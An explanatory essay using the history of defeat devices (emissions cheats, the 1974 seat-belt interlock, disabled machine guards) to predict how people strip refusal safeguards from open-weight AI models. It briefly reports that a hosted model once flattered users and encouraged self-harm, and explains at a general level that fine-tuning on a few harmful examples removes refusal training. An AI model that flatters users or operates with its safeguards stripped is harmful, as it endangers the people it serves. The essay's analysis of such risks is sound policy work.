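# What defeat devices for safety interlocks predict about the removal of AI safeguards

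## Interlocks, defeat devices and AI safeguards

A defeat device is a part, program or trick that stops a product's safeguard from working or makes it report falsely that its condition is met. People have fitted them to cars, engines and factory machines for decades, mostly because a safeguard slowed them down, made them less comfortable or cost them money. A simple example is a weight hung on a steering wheel. Some driver-assistance systems warn a driver who lets go of the wheel, and the weight prevents the warning because it registers as a hand. In June 2018 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2018), told a company to end US sales of a product that silenced this warning. The company had marketed it as a "nag reduction device" for Teslas.

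People also remove the safeguards on AI models. Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests, but when a model is published for download, someone with a little skill can alter it so that it stops declining and post the altered copy online. Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 of these uncensored models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, all posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. The count is rough, because an AI classifier sorted the entries in a single pass and nobody measured its error rate. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found a similar total of 11,598.

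People use both steering-wheel weights and uncensored models to get around a safeguard that somebody else chose. The person who finds the safeguard a nuisance has the product in hand, and much of the danger from removing it falls on other people. Regulators and engineers have long records of which safeguards people disabled in that situation and which they left alone. The record for AI covers only a few years, so the older cases may help predict which AI safeguards people will remove. One large difference is that a weight serves one car, whereas an altered model serves everybody who downloads it.

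### Terms

A safeguard is any mechanism meant to keep people from using a product in a dangerous or forbidden way. An interlock is a safeguard that blocks a machine from working until a safety condition holds, such as a press that will not close while its gate is open. An alarm that sounds without stopping the machine is a safeguard but not an interlock.

Tampering means changing a product after sale, or a model after release, so that a safeguard no longer works. A holder is anyone who has the product or model and can modify it. A holder can also defeat a safeguard without tampering. The steering-wheel weight, for example, feeds a false signal to the car's sensor but leaves the car unmodified. The nearest AI equivalent is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that an unmodified model complies with a request it would normally refuse. An uncensored model, by contrast, is a product of tampering. *TAMPERBENCH*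 (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for such changes, uses "tampering" to mean modifying a model's learned parameters or the internal representations it computes while handling a request.

### "Defeat device" in emissions law

Emissions law uses the term more narrowly. US federal regulations for cars (eCFR) define a defeat device as an auxiliary emission control device that makes the emission controls less effective under conditions reasonably expected in normal driving. An auxiliary emission control device is any element of design that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed or some other parameter in order to activate, delay, modulate or switch off part of the emission controls. "Element of design" includes software, so a few lines of engine code can qualify as a defeat device.

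The definition excludes a device if the official test cycle substantially includes the conditions in which it acts, if the vehicle needs it to protect against damage or accident, if it does no more than starting the engine requires, or if it keeps an emergency vehicle from losing power during a response. eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* has nearly the same text for heavy-duty engines.

The EU's Regulation 715/2007 combines the two US steps in one sentence, in language that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016) called nearly identical to the US wording. Article 5(2), which the Dutch approval authority RDW quotes in *Light-Duty Vehicles*, prohibits defeat devices, with exceptions. Proving that a car contains one is hard, as ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* stresses, because an investigator has to show both that something senses the driving conditions and that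 it weakens the emission controls in normal use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, introduces the term "manipulation device" for a design element that lets a vehicle appear compliant in the test although it breaks the rules on the road, or that manipulates data about sensors, energy consumption, electric range or battery durability. Euro 7 took effect for new types of car and van on 29 November 2026, as Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reported that day. It extends to all new cars and vans a year later, and the old regulation lapses in July 2030.

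All of these definitions describe something that the manufacturer builds in. In the United States, a device that the owner adds falls instead under section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act, which EPA's *Aftermarket Defeat Devices and Tampering are Illegal and Undermine Vehicle Emissions Controls* (2020) explains. One clause prohibits making, selling or installing a part whose principal effect is to bypass or disable an emission control, if the person knows or should know that it will be used that way. Another prohibits knowingly removing or disabling the control itself. Euro 7 also treats tampering separately, and its ban applies to "economic operators and independent operators", businesses ranging from importers to repair shops.

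Someone who downloads an AI model and removes its refusals is in a similar position to an owner who fits a defeat device, so owner-fitted devices are a closer precedent than manufacturer-fitted ones. A manufacturer that cheats makes one decision for a whole fleet, and one investigation can expose it. Owners decide individually, for their own reasons, and there are too many of them for inspectors to visit them all.

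### The holder's choice

A bare cost-benefit rule captures most of what the cases have in common. Removal pays when

B > C + pF

where B is what the holder gains from removal, C is what removal costs in money, effort and risk to the holder, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty.

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people own a machine with an interlock. Removing it is worth $1,000 to the 50 who use the machine all day and $200 to the other 950. A mechanic charges $300 for the job, 2 per cent of those who have it done get caught, and the fine is $5,000. The right-hand side is 300 + 0.02 × 5,000 = $400, so the 50 heavy users remove the interlock and the others do not. If the legislature raises the fine to $50,000, the right-hand side becomes $1,300 and nobody gains by removing it. If the fine is instead left at $5,000 and someone posts a free program that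 does the mechanic's work, C drops to $10. The right-hand side is then $110, and all 1,000 owners gain by removing the interlock.

A copyable removal, which one person makes and others can duplicate with almost no effort or expense, is very different from a visit to a mechanic. The first person may spend weeks on it, but everyone after that only has to find and install the copy, so even people with quite a weak motive to defeat the safeguard do so.

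Actual penalties tend to be smaller than the statutory maximum, which under the Clean Air Act was $4,819 for each defeat device in 2020. Performance Diesel, which had sold at least 5,549 products that defeat diesel emission controls, settled in 2019 for $1.1 million, or about $198 a product, because it showed that it couldn't pay more. EPA's *Stopping Aftermarket Defeat Devices for Vehicles and Engines* records 172 civil cases and $55.5 million in penalties from fiscal year 2020 through 2023, in a campaign that concentrated on makers and suppliers rather than truck owners. For an individual owner, pF from the federal government was therefore close to zero, and enforcement worked by raising C, because it made the parts harder to buy.

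The same terms fit AI fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from a downloaded model, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Skill is part of C, and incentive is part of B. But a ready-made uncensored copy removes most of the need for skill, so a lack of skill is an obstacle only for people who would have to remove the safeguards themselves.

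The rule assumes that people weigh their options, but many act from habit, irritation or principle. It also doesn't cover the accidental removal of safeguards, which happens with AI models but seldom with machine guards.

### Weights, refusal training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next fragment of text, which software uses to build an answer piece by piece. The weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the function does. Training starts from more or less arbitrary numbers and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the predictions better fit an enormous body of text. Nobody types in facts or rules. A finished model is a set of files full of numbers, plus a fairly short program to run them.

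After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. In refusal training, the developer then trains it further on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, adjusting its weights until it is likely to decline such requests. The model keeps what it learned earlier about chemistry or computer intrusion. Refusal is another learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as that knowledge, rather than a separate lock in front of it.

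Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it writes in the house style. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, and whoever holds the model can undo it with more fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues review research reporting that a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals. They also tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind that left most of its ability intact.

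Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this as a separate risk, with ordinary and widely used training sets among the causes. The law firm in the example never chose to have a model that helps with crimes and gains nothing from one, so B is zero, but the safeguard may weaken anyway.

### Open-weight and hosted models

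Whether a user can do any of this depends on who has the weights. The developer of an open-weight model has published them, so anyone can run and change the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from systems that a company keeps for internal use to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. The download is the important step, because the developer can then neither see nor control what happens to the model.

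Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, set out what changes at that step. In terms of what a user can do, it comes to this:

| Can the user... | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| change the weights? | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one | Yes |
| switch off filters that screen requests and answers? | No | Yes |
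| keep a copy and pass it on? | No | Yes |
| work without the developer watching? | Generally not; the developer can monitor use and withdraw access | Yes |
| avoid a later fix? | No | Yes, by not installing it |

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the last row. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Euro 7 requires carmakers to fix any weakness that invites tampering once someone finds it, by software update or other means. The developer of an open-weight model can release a similar update, but it helps only where the people running the model choose to adopt it.

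Strictly speaking, users of a hosted model are not holders. They can try to get past its safeguards with prompts, or misuse a fine-tuning service that the developer monitors, but they cannot change the model's weights directly. For someone with a downloaded model on a private computer, p is close to zero until the person publishes the altered model or uses it in a way that others notice.

### What other industries can tell us about AI

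Seat belts, power presses, diesel trucks and language models share almost no technology. If the same circumstance precedes widespread removal of safeguards in several of these fields, the engineering is unlikely to explain the pattern, and that circumstance could plausibly contribute to the removal of AI safeguards too. Based on the terms of the inequality, the circumstances to examine are how much the safeguard interferes with ordinary use, whether removing it takes a specialist or only a download, and whether anyone could notice the removal. Cases where a safeguard survived matter at least as much, but they are harder to find because regulators write reports about the ones that failed.

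The percentage of owners who disabled a machine's guard can't be used to predict how many people will remove AI safeguards. If a third of owners disabled the guard, that figure reflects how much it hindered those owners, in that decade and under that inspectorate. The available counts also measure different things. The EPA's 172 are concluded cases, each involving anywhere from a handful to thousands of devices, while the 3,471 uncensored models are entries on a website, and their number is weak evidence of how many people use them. For AI, even an exact measure of the share of people with a model who tamper with it would be a poor guide to how many could use it without safeguards, because if only one in a million removed them, the rest could still download the modified model.

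## The 1974 seat-belt interlock and its repeal

For a little over a year, new cars in the United States would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The federal government imposed this interlock on all car buyers at once. It also paid researchers to count belt use from street corners while owners got used to the interlock, learned to disable it and complained to Congress. The researchers' reports record in unusual detail who disabled the interlock, how and why.

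Front lap belts had been standard equipment since 1964 and shoulder belts since 1968, but few people wore them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) cites a survey of cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years in which 9 to 16 per cent of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1 to 6 per cent wore both. The National Safety Council received $51.5 million worth of public-service airtime to promote seat belts in 1968 and ran similar campaigns in 1972 and 1973, but according to *Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems in Automobiles*, people interviewed reported no change in their habits.

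### The buzzer and its loopholes

NHTSA preferred passive restraints, such as air bags, which protect people without their having to do anything. Technical and political problems delayed them, so from 1 January 1972 the agency let carmakers install a warning instead, and nearly all of them did. A light flashed and a buzzer sounded for at least a minute if the car was in gear and the driver or front passenger had not buckled up.

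The sensor registered whether the belt was out of its retractor, not whether anybody was wearing it, so a belt left buckled silenced the buzzer permanently. Drivers fastened the belt once and tucked it behind the seat, or knotted it so that it could not retract. Both methods were free and did not damage the car.

*Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (Cohen and Brown, 1973) lists several early studies of the buzzer, which disagreed. Ford found belt use of 54 per cent among owners of cars with the warning and 29 per cent among owners of cars without it, though people who had owned their car for three months wore belts about 17 per cent less than those who had owned it for one month. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found almost no effect, with 18 per cent belted in cars with the buzzer and 16 per cent in cars without it.

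### How the interlock worked

The interlock became compulsory on cars built from 15 August 1973, the 1974 models. NHTSA meant it to defeat both the tucked belt and the knot, and it did so by checking the order of events:

1. A switch in the seat registered that somebody had sat down.
2. A sensor in the belt registered that the belt was latched, or at least four inches further out than when stowed.
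3. A logic unit accepted the belt signal only if it came after the seat signal. A belt that was already buckled or knotted when the driver sat down did not count.
4. The starter motor worked only when this sequence was complete for each occupied front seat.

The interlock acted only on the starter, so unfastening a belt during the trip set off a warning but did not stop the engine. The 1974 cars also had a new belt, with the lap and shoulder parts permanently joined. Earlier shoulder belts were separate, and most drivers left them hooked to the roof.

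Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, warned that a driver who rose slightly to reach a wallet might have to buckle up again. Chrysler's chief safety engineer, Roy Haeusler, regarded the interlock as a reminder, not a "compeller", because a driver could still buckle the belt and sit on it. But the driver had to do this again every time he got out of the car and back in, so cheating took about as much effort as wearing the belt.

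Drivers had to buckle up even to warm the engine or move the car a few feet in the driveway. The equipment also broke. In *Safety Belt Interlock System*, a survey for NHTSA, Westefeld and Phillips (1975) interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 models by telephone. Nineteen per cent reported a malfunction, and 9 per cent said the car had failed to start even with the belt fastened. About half of those who reported a malfunction were still driving with it.

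### Why the rental-car trial misled NHTSA

NHTSA had first tested the idea on federal employees. Perel and Ziegler (1971), in *An Evaluation of a Safety Belt Interlock System*, put prototype interlocks in 18 government pool cars and lent the cars to employees for business trips. Of the 120 people who returned usable questionnaires, 95 per cent wore the belts, and 69 per cent would not have objected to requiring interlocks in all new cars. Perel and Ziegler cautioned that the respondents were mostly highly educated men, and 67 per cent of them already wore belts on more than half their trips, against a national average of perhaps 30 to 40 per cent.

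The larger trial took place in Fayetteville, North Carolina, between September 1972 and January 1973. Cohen and Brown fitted rental cars with four systems, one after another, and put a counter in the boot to record engine starts and belt pulls. Renters used a belt on 23 per cent of trips with no warning system, 51 per cent with the 1972 buzzer, and 49 per cent with a one-piece belt and a warning that checked the sequence. With the starter interlock added, the figure was 56 per cent. The differences among the last three were not statistically significant, and the interlock phase, which ran over Christmas in poor flying weather, produced only 94 interviews. The Department of Transportation had already issued the interlock standard when the report came out in April 1973.

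The trial measured belt use among renters, who were a poor guide to how owners would behave. Someone renting a car for three days would get only that long to enjoy a disabled interlock, and would first have to work out how to disable it in an unfamiliar car that belonged to somebody else, while an owner would benefit for years from the same few minutes of work. In the inequality B > C + pF, B was close to zero for renters.

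Later figures support this. In the winter of 1973–74, observers working for Westefeld and Phillips watched 1974 rental cars returning to the Miami, Chicago and Los Angeles airports, and found that 82 per cent of people in the front seats were wearing a belt. Interviewers then questioned 8,699 people who were not wearing the shoulder belt properly, the group most likely to have tampered with the system. Only 1 per cent had disconnected it. Among drivers of privately owned 1974 cars, 33 per cent said somebody had disabled their interlock.

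Nineteen per cent of the people interviewed at the airports said the interlock in their rental car was already out of order when they collected it. At Toronto's airport, where cars had a mixture of interlocks and reminders, inspectors found twice as many systems out of order as working. Some had presumably broken, but where a customer or an employee had disabled one, every later renter was free of it without having to do anything.

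In the Fayetteville trial's questionnaire, a third of the renters who drove with the interlock said they would disconnect it if it came in their own car. About 90 people answered, so the match with the later 33 per cent is partly luck. Still, their answers were a far better forecast than the counters' record of what renters did in Hertz's cars. Anyone who tests an AI safeguard on volunteers with no use for forbidden answers risks repeating NHTSA's mistake.

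### Belt use on the road

The Transportation Research Board summarises counts of belt use that L. S. Robertson published in 1975, taken at 138 sites in and around six American cities. In 1974 models, 59 per cent of drivers wore a belt, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. The buzzer again appeared almost useless, since belt use in 1972 models was 25 per cent with it and 23 per cent without.

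NHTSA's own study covered 19 metropolitan areas. Observers stood at the kerb, looked into cars that had stopped at traffic lights and wrote down who was wearing what, along with the number plate, which state registration offices used to confirm the model year. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, put belt use in 1974 at about 28 per cent for 1973 models and 67 per cent for 1974 models. The second figure covers most of a year and hides a steep fall:

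| Month | 1974 models, any belt | 1974 models, lap and shoulder | 1973 models, any belt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1974 | 76% | 64% | 27% |
| July 1974 | 73% | 44% | 24% |
| October 1974 | 51% | 41% | 28% |
| June 1975 | 43% | 35% | 20% |

Differences in who bought new cars probably do not explain most of the gap between the two model years. Of 1,284 drivers who seldom or never wore a belt in their older car, 52 per cent said they wore one in their 1974 model. The shoulder-belt figures are harder to attribute to the interlock, because the one-piece belt arrived at the same time. In Fayetteville, 7 per cent of renters with the old belt and buzzer said they used the shoulder belt on most short trips, compared with 63 per cent of those with the one-piece belt and sequence check. The starter lock added only about 15 points more.

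The interviews detected two causes of the decline. More drivers reported malfunctions as the equipment aged, from 17 per cent in the first six months to 26 per cent after 15 to 18 months. Over the same period, the share with a disabled interlock rose from 30 to 40 per cent. The sharpest drop, between July and October 1974, came just before the repeal. Publicity may have encouraged people to disable their interlocks, but the counts are not enough to tell whether it did.

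### Who disabled it, and why

In addition to the 33 per cent of drivers whose interlock was disabled, 13 per cent got around it at least some of the time, most often by buckling the belt behind their backs. The remaining 54 per cent used the system roughly as NHTSA intended.

Disabling the interlock was easy. Most people who knew how it had been done said that someone had pulled out a single plug. Two-thirds of the men with a disabled interlock had disabled it themselves, while women more often named a relative. Mechanics and dealers together accounted for about a fifth of the cases. Another 23 per cent of all drivers had a working interlock and wanted to be rid of it. When asked why they still had it, about a third of this group said that they had never got around to disabling it, about a fifth thought the job too complicated, and fewer than a tenth mentioned the law.

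The people who drove most were the most likely to have a disabled interlock. The share was 43 per cent among those driving 20,000 miles or more a year and 28 per cent among those driving under 10,000. The cost-benefit rule predicts this, since disabling the interlock takes the same effort for everyone but saves heavy drivers more buckling. The pattern is especially bad for safety because these drivers also spend the most time exposed to crashes.

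Drivers who bypassed the interlock complained chiefly of inconvenience, physical discomfort and having to buckle up for short trips. Forty-six per cent of all drivers had bypassed it in some way, and those who did so and opposed it on principle made up 5 per cent of all drivers. Westefeld and Phillips also built a discomfort index. Seventy-two per cent of drivers with no complaints reported wearing both belts, compared with 7 per cent of those with the most. The difference is somewhat inflated because two of the index's five items concern people who bypassed the interlock or misplaced the shoulder belt because of discomfort, but it is too large for that to explain all of it.

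### The repeal

Principle played a larger part in Congress. Time's *SAFETY* reported that the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement after receiving many letters from constituents. Time (1974) predicted that future historians would be amazed at the fury that "loud buzzing sounds" had aroused in Americans. Louis Wyman, a congressman from New Hampshire, had led the repeal effort, and his version would also have protected buyers from compulsory air bags. But some senators on the Commerce Committee wanted to require air bags, Automotive Fleet (1974) reported. Congress completed the repeal in October.

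President Gerald Ford signed the bill on 27 October 1974. In his statement (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1974), he called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual" and urged all Americans to buckle up. Two days later NHTSA deleted the requirement.

The law restricted warning buzzers as well as the interlock. Under the wording preserved in U.S. Code (2009), a safety standard could not "require or allow" a carmaker to comply by using a belt interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. NHTSA replaced the old system with a light and a buzzer that each lasted four to eight seconds.

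The eight-second reminder that replaced the interlock had little or no effect on belt use. In 1975 Westefeld and Phillips modified 818 rental cars at Phoenix airport and observed belt use as the cars were returned over 19 weeks (*Effectiveness of Various Safety Belt Warning Systems*, 1976). With the reminder, 13.1 per cent of people wore both belts, compared with 12.8 per cent with no reminder. The shares wearing at least a lap belt were 14.3 and 14.5 per cent, respectively.

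Combining the sequence check with a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up did raise use of any belt, to 23.5 per cent. Neither part had a significant effect alone. That makes sense, because a driver can wait for a short warning to end, and without a sequence check can turn off a lasting one by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat. Congress had restricted buzzers but not lights, so NHTSA could have required this combination. Instead, it kept the eight-second reminder, which was still the federal standard in 2004.

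### Did the interlock fail?

Judged by belt use, the interlock did not fail. Eight months after the repeal, with many interlocks disabled, people in 1974 models were still more than twice as likely to wear a belt as people in 1973 models. The interlock can still be called a failure because belt use was falling fast and the backlash took away stronger reminders as well. The Transportation Research Board points out that a safeguard can provoke so much disabling or political action that it has no effect, whatever it could have achieved.

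The interlock was repealed because drivers disliked it, not because they disabled it. Fifty-nine per cent of drivers had an unfavourable impression of it, far more than had disabled it. Even among those who usually wore both belts, 41 per cent disliked it. Those who would have buckled up anyway got no extra protection, but they still had to buckle up to move the car in the driveway, and sometimes the car would not start at all. The vote in Congress removed the interlock from every future car, not just from the cars of owners who had pulled the plug, so it also affected the 39 per cent of drivers who had a working interlock and did not want to disable it.

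The starter lock may not even have been the part that raised belt use. For a short period in the 1975 model year, carmakers shipped cars with the starter lock disconnected but the sequence check and continuous light and buzzer intact. Westefeld and Phillips asked owners of 1975 models about their belts:

| System when the car was new | Drivers who reported wearing a belt | Cars with that system still intact | Average months owned |
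| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interlock | 50% | 52% | 10.7 |
| Continuous light and buzzer with sequence check | 70% | 80% | 9.7 |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 96% | 7.7 |
| None | 24% | – | – |

Owners left the short reminder working in almost all cars, but it raised belt use little. They disabled almost half of the interlocks within a year, and belt use was highest with the continuous warning. The comparison is limited because owners were not randomly assigned their cars and described the original equipment from memory. In the smaller group whom observers had also seen on the road, the gap between systems was narrower but the order was the same: belt use was 65 per cent with the continuous warning, 50 with the interlock, 44 with the short reminder and 31 with nothing. In the Toronto rental study, the interlock produced the highest belt use of three systems, but renters seldom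 disable equipment, so that setting would favour the interlock.

The interlock probably doubled belt use for a time, and most of that gain probably came from a warning that people could neither wait out nor easily fool. Locking the starter gave owners a much stronger motive to defeat the whole system.

### Belt use after 1974

Belt use fell after the repeal. In *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, Robertson found that two-thirds of drivers in 1976 models wore no belt, and results were similar for 1974 and 1975 models. *Seat Belt Usage Down* (Automotive Fleet, 1977) reported a federal count of about 54,000 drivers in 11 cities. Belt use was 29.2 per cent in 1974 models and fell with each later model year, to 19.8 per cent in 1977 models. By 1984 the observed national rate was 14 per cent.

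NHTSA returned to passive restraints. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, but offered to drop the requirement if states containing two-thirds of the population passed laws making people wear belts. The car industry lobbied hard for those laws. New York passed the first in 1984, and 42 states and the District of Columbia had one by 1992. The laws did not meet Dole's conditions in time, so carmakers had to provide automatic protection anyway.

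Automakers first tried automatic belts. Some ran along a motorised track above the door and closed around the occupant's shoulder, but the occupant still had to fasten the lap belt by hand. General Motors attached the whole belt to the door, and most people unlatched it and used it like an ordinary one. Surveys found some increase in belt use, but the belts were cumbersome and unreliable, and the industry soon switched to air bags.

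An air bag requires no action from the user and does not delay the driver or rub anyone's neck, so for most people B is zero and there is no reason to remove it. But it also protects people less than a belt does. The Transportation Research Board cites estimates that an air bag alone cuts the risk of death by about 10 per cent, whereas a belt cuts it by about 45 per cent for people in the front of a car. Some owners did have a good reason to switch their air bags off once it became clear that the bags could injure or kill children. NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress* describes measures the agency announced in November 1996, including cut-off switches for vehicles without a rear seat and permission for dealers to deactivate the bags on request.

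Belt laws had the larger effect on behaviour. Observed use rose from 14 per cent in 1984 to 62 per cent in 1992 and 75 per cent in 2002. A belt law penalises people for not wearing a belt, so they cannot avoid it by unplugging a device. Enforcement also seems to matter. In 2002, use was 80 per cent in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69 per cent in the other states. Use averaged 6 percentage points higher in states where the fine and court costs came to $30 or more than in states where they came to less. States with strict laws may differ in other ways. North Carolina's "Click It or Ticket" campaign of publicised police checks, which began in 1993, became a model for most of the country.

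Stronger reminders came back as a voluntary feature. In 1998 a petitioner asked NHTSA to require better reminders, and the agency replied that it had no authority to require a sound outside the eight-second window. Ford then introduced BeltMinder in the 2000 model year. It resumed the reminder about 65 seconds into an unbelted trip, chiming for six seconds, pausing for thirty and repeating the cycle for up to five minutes.

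In 2012 Congress loosened the old ban. U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* (2013) still prevents NHTSA from requiring a belt interlock, but it now lets a standard allow one as an option. The eight-second limit on buzzers is also gone, so NHTSA can now require reminders that last until people buckle up.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since tested a milder interlock, which lets the engine start but keeps an unbelted driver from shifting out of park. Automotive Fleet reported that it was considerably more effective than enhanced reminders at getting unbelted drivers to buckle up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reported that some participants bypassed it, which reduced the benefit. The interlock also initially blocked all sixteen participants who said they always wore a belt, because they habitually put the car in gear before buckling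 up. Even so, about 80 per cent of all participants said they would find such a device acceptable in their own vehicle.

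## Why workers disable machine guards

Factories provide better evidence than the 1974 seat-belt interlock about which safeguards people disable and during which jobs. The interlock did the same thing in every car, whereas factory guards come in several kinds and workers run, adjust, clean and repair the machines. Much of the evidence comes from Germany, where the statutory accident insurers, now under the umbrella body DGUV, have surveyed safety specialists twice.

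### What an interlocked guard does

A guard is a door, hood or fence that keeps people away from a machine's dangerous parts. An interlock prevents the machine from starting while the guard is open and triggers a stop command if somebody opens the guard during operation, as defined in the international standard ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (2024). Some guards also stay locked until the danger has passed, which matters if a heavy spindle takes a while to stop turning.

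In many interlocks, a switch on the frame detects an actuator on the door, such as a metal tongue, a magnet or a radio tag. Because the switch detects only the actuator, a spare one left in the switch lets the machine run with the door open.

A good guard hardly bothers the operator during ordinary production, but it can get in the way of other tasks. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey from 2020 to 2022 in which 63.3 per cent of respondents named fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52.1 per cent named setting up and adjustment, and 51.1 per cent named repair. All three often require the worker to watch the machine move, to see where a part jams or whether the tool meets the metal in the right place, but opening the guard stops the machine.

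Some machines have to run with their guards open during setting up. If the manufacturer hasn't provided a special operating mode for this, defeating the guard may be the only way to do the job. According to *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019), this mode must switch off the automatic control, reduce speed or power if possible, and require an enabling device, which lets the machine move only while the worker holds a control.

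### Two surveys, eighteen years apart

In 2004, 940 people who worked in metalworking firms or inspected them filled in the shorter of two questionnaires for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). About 65 per cent were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were on training courses. Respondents estimated on average that 37 per cent of protective devices were defeated, which *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides into 14 per cent permanently and 23 per cent temporarily.

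The long questionnaire covered 202 machines. Inspectors completed it when they found a defeated guard on a routine visit or staff pointed one out, and they questioned the operator where they could. Because every machine in this group had a defeated guard, the data can show how and why people defeat guards, but not how common it is.

For the later survey, DGUV recruited 839 people through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media. Just under 70 per cent were safety professionals. They estimated the percentage of machines with defeated safeguards in the companies they looked after.

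| | Published 2006 | 2020–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Sector | Metalworking | All sectors |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

Much of the fall from 37 to 27.2 per cent could come from the change of sectors rather than from progress. In wood and metal firms, the group closest to the one in the 2006 study, the later figure was 39.6 per cent. Chemical and raw-materials firms, at 22.4 per cent, and energy, textile, electrical and media firms, at 23.6 per cent, pulled the average down.

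Disabling guards has probably become somewhat rarer in metalworking, but nobody can say by how much. The earlier figure of 37 per cent refers to guards, while the later 39.6 per cent refers to machines. If a workshop has ten machines with four guards each, and workers have disabled one guard on each of four machines, then 40 per cent of the machines are affected but only 10 per cent of the guards. The later share of disabled guards could therefore be well below 37 per cent. A 2006 press release that DGUV still carries added to the confusion by applying the 37 per cent to machines. Of the later respondents, 57.3 per cent thought that fewer machines were affected than ten years earlier, and 18.5 per cent thought more were.

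Both totals are estimates, mostly by safety staff, rather than counts. The 2006 researchers rejected a full count because the metalworking insurers alone had about 133,000 member firms. The estimates also depend on who answers. In 2006 the firms' own safety specialists put the share at just under a third, significantly below the average for all respondents. The later survey may have attracted people who had already run into the problem, and their answers varied widely.

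### What the 202 machines showed

Most of the machines were fairly new, with 58 per cent dating from 1995 or later, according to DGUV's full report (in German). About half carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Defeating the guard took about 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool or key. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown how to do it, and in ten the means of doing it came with the machine.

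About a quarter of operators said that defeating the guard made the work faster, and another common reason was a better view of the process. In just over 9 per cent of cases, the work required defeating the guard. Only 3 per cent regarded it as a sporting challenge. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the danger at 4.23 on average and operators rated it at 2.53. Only 7 per cent of operators felt unsafe. According to the report, people who have worked at such a machine many times without an injury come to think it harmless. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on the 202 machines, though the defeated guards did not necessarily cause all of them.

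In 69 per cent of cases where somebody had defeated a guard for a particular operating state, the guard stayed defeated when the machine went back to automatic running. A job that comes up once a month can therefore leave a machine unguarded all the time. The next person to use the machine may not know, and 5 per cent of the operators did not know that their machine's guard was defeated.

### Which guards, and in which firms

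The later survey's comparison of safeguards is more useful than its total, because the same people answered the same questions about each type. Of the respondents, 45.4 per cent said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. The figure was 32.1 per cent for fixed guards, such as fences and covers, and 14.9 per cent for light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats.

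DGUV attributes the low figure to these devices being less of a hindrance, which is the most likely main cause. A light barrier leaves the view clear, and nobody has to open or close it. Other causes could explain part of the gap, since a firm with no light barriers has none to defeat, and some door switches are very easy to fool. But removing a fence is not obviously easier than disabling a light barrier, and respondents reported defeated fixed guards about twice as often. The 2006 respondents had also said that people seldom defeated light curtains and laser scanners.

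Managers' tolerance of defeat seems to matter too. Respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines were affected where managers tolerated defeat, compared with 22.9 per cent where they did not. For permanent defeat, the figures were 10.9 and 5.7 per cent. In the inequality B > C + pF, a supervisor who ignores defeat brings the expected penalty, pF, close to zero.

The causation in that comparison could partly run the other way. DGUV asked whether a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and managers are more likely to notice one where many guards are defeated. Firm size also confounds the comparison. Firms with fewer than 50 employees had defeated safeguards on 37.1 per cent of machines, against 23.1 per cent in large firms, and their managers were also more likely to know about them.

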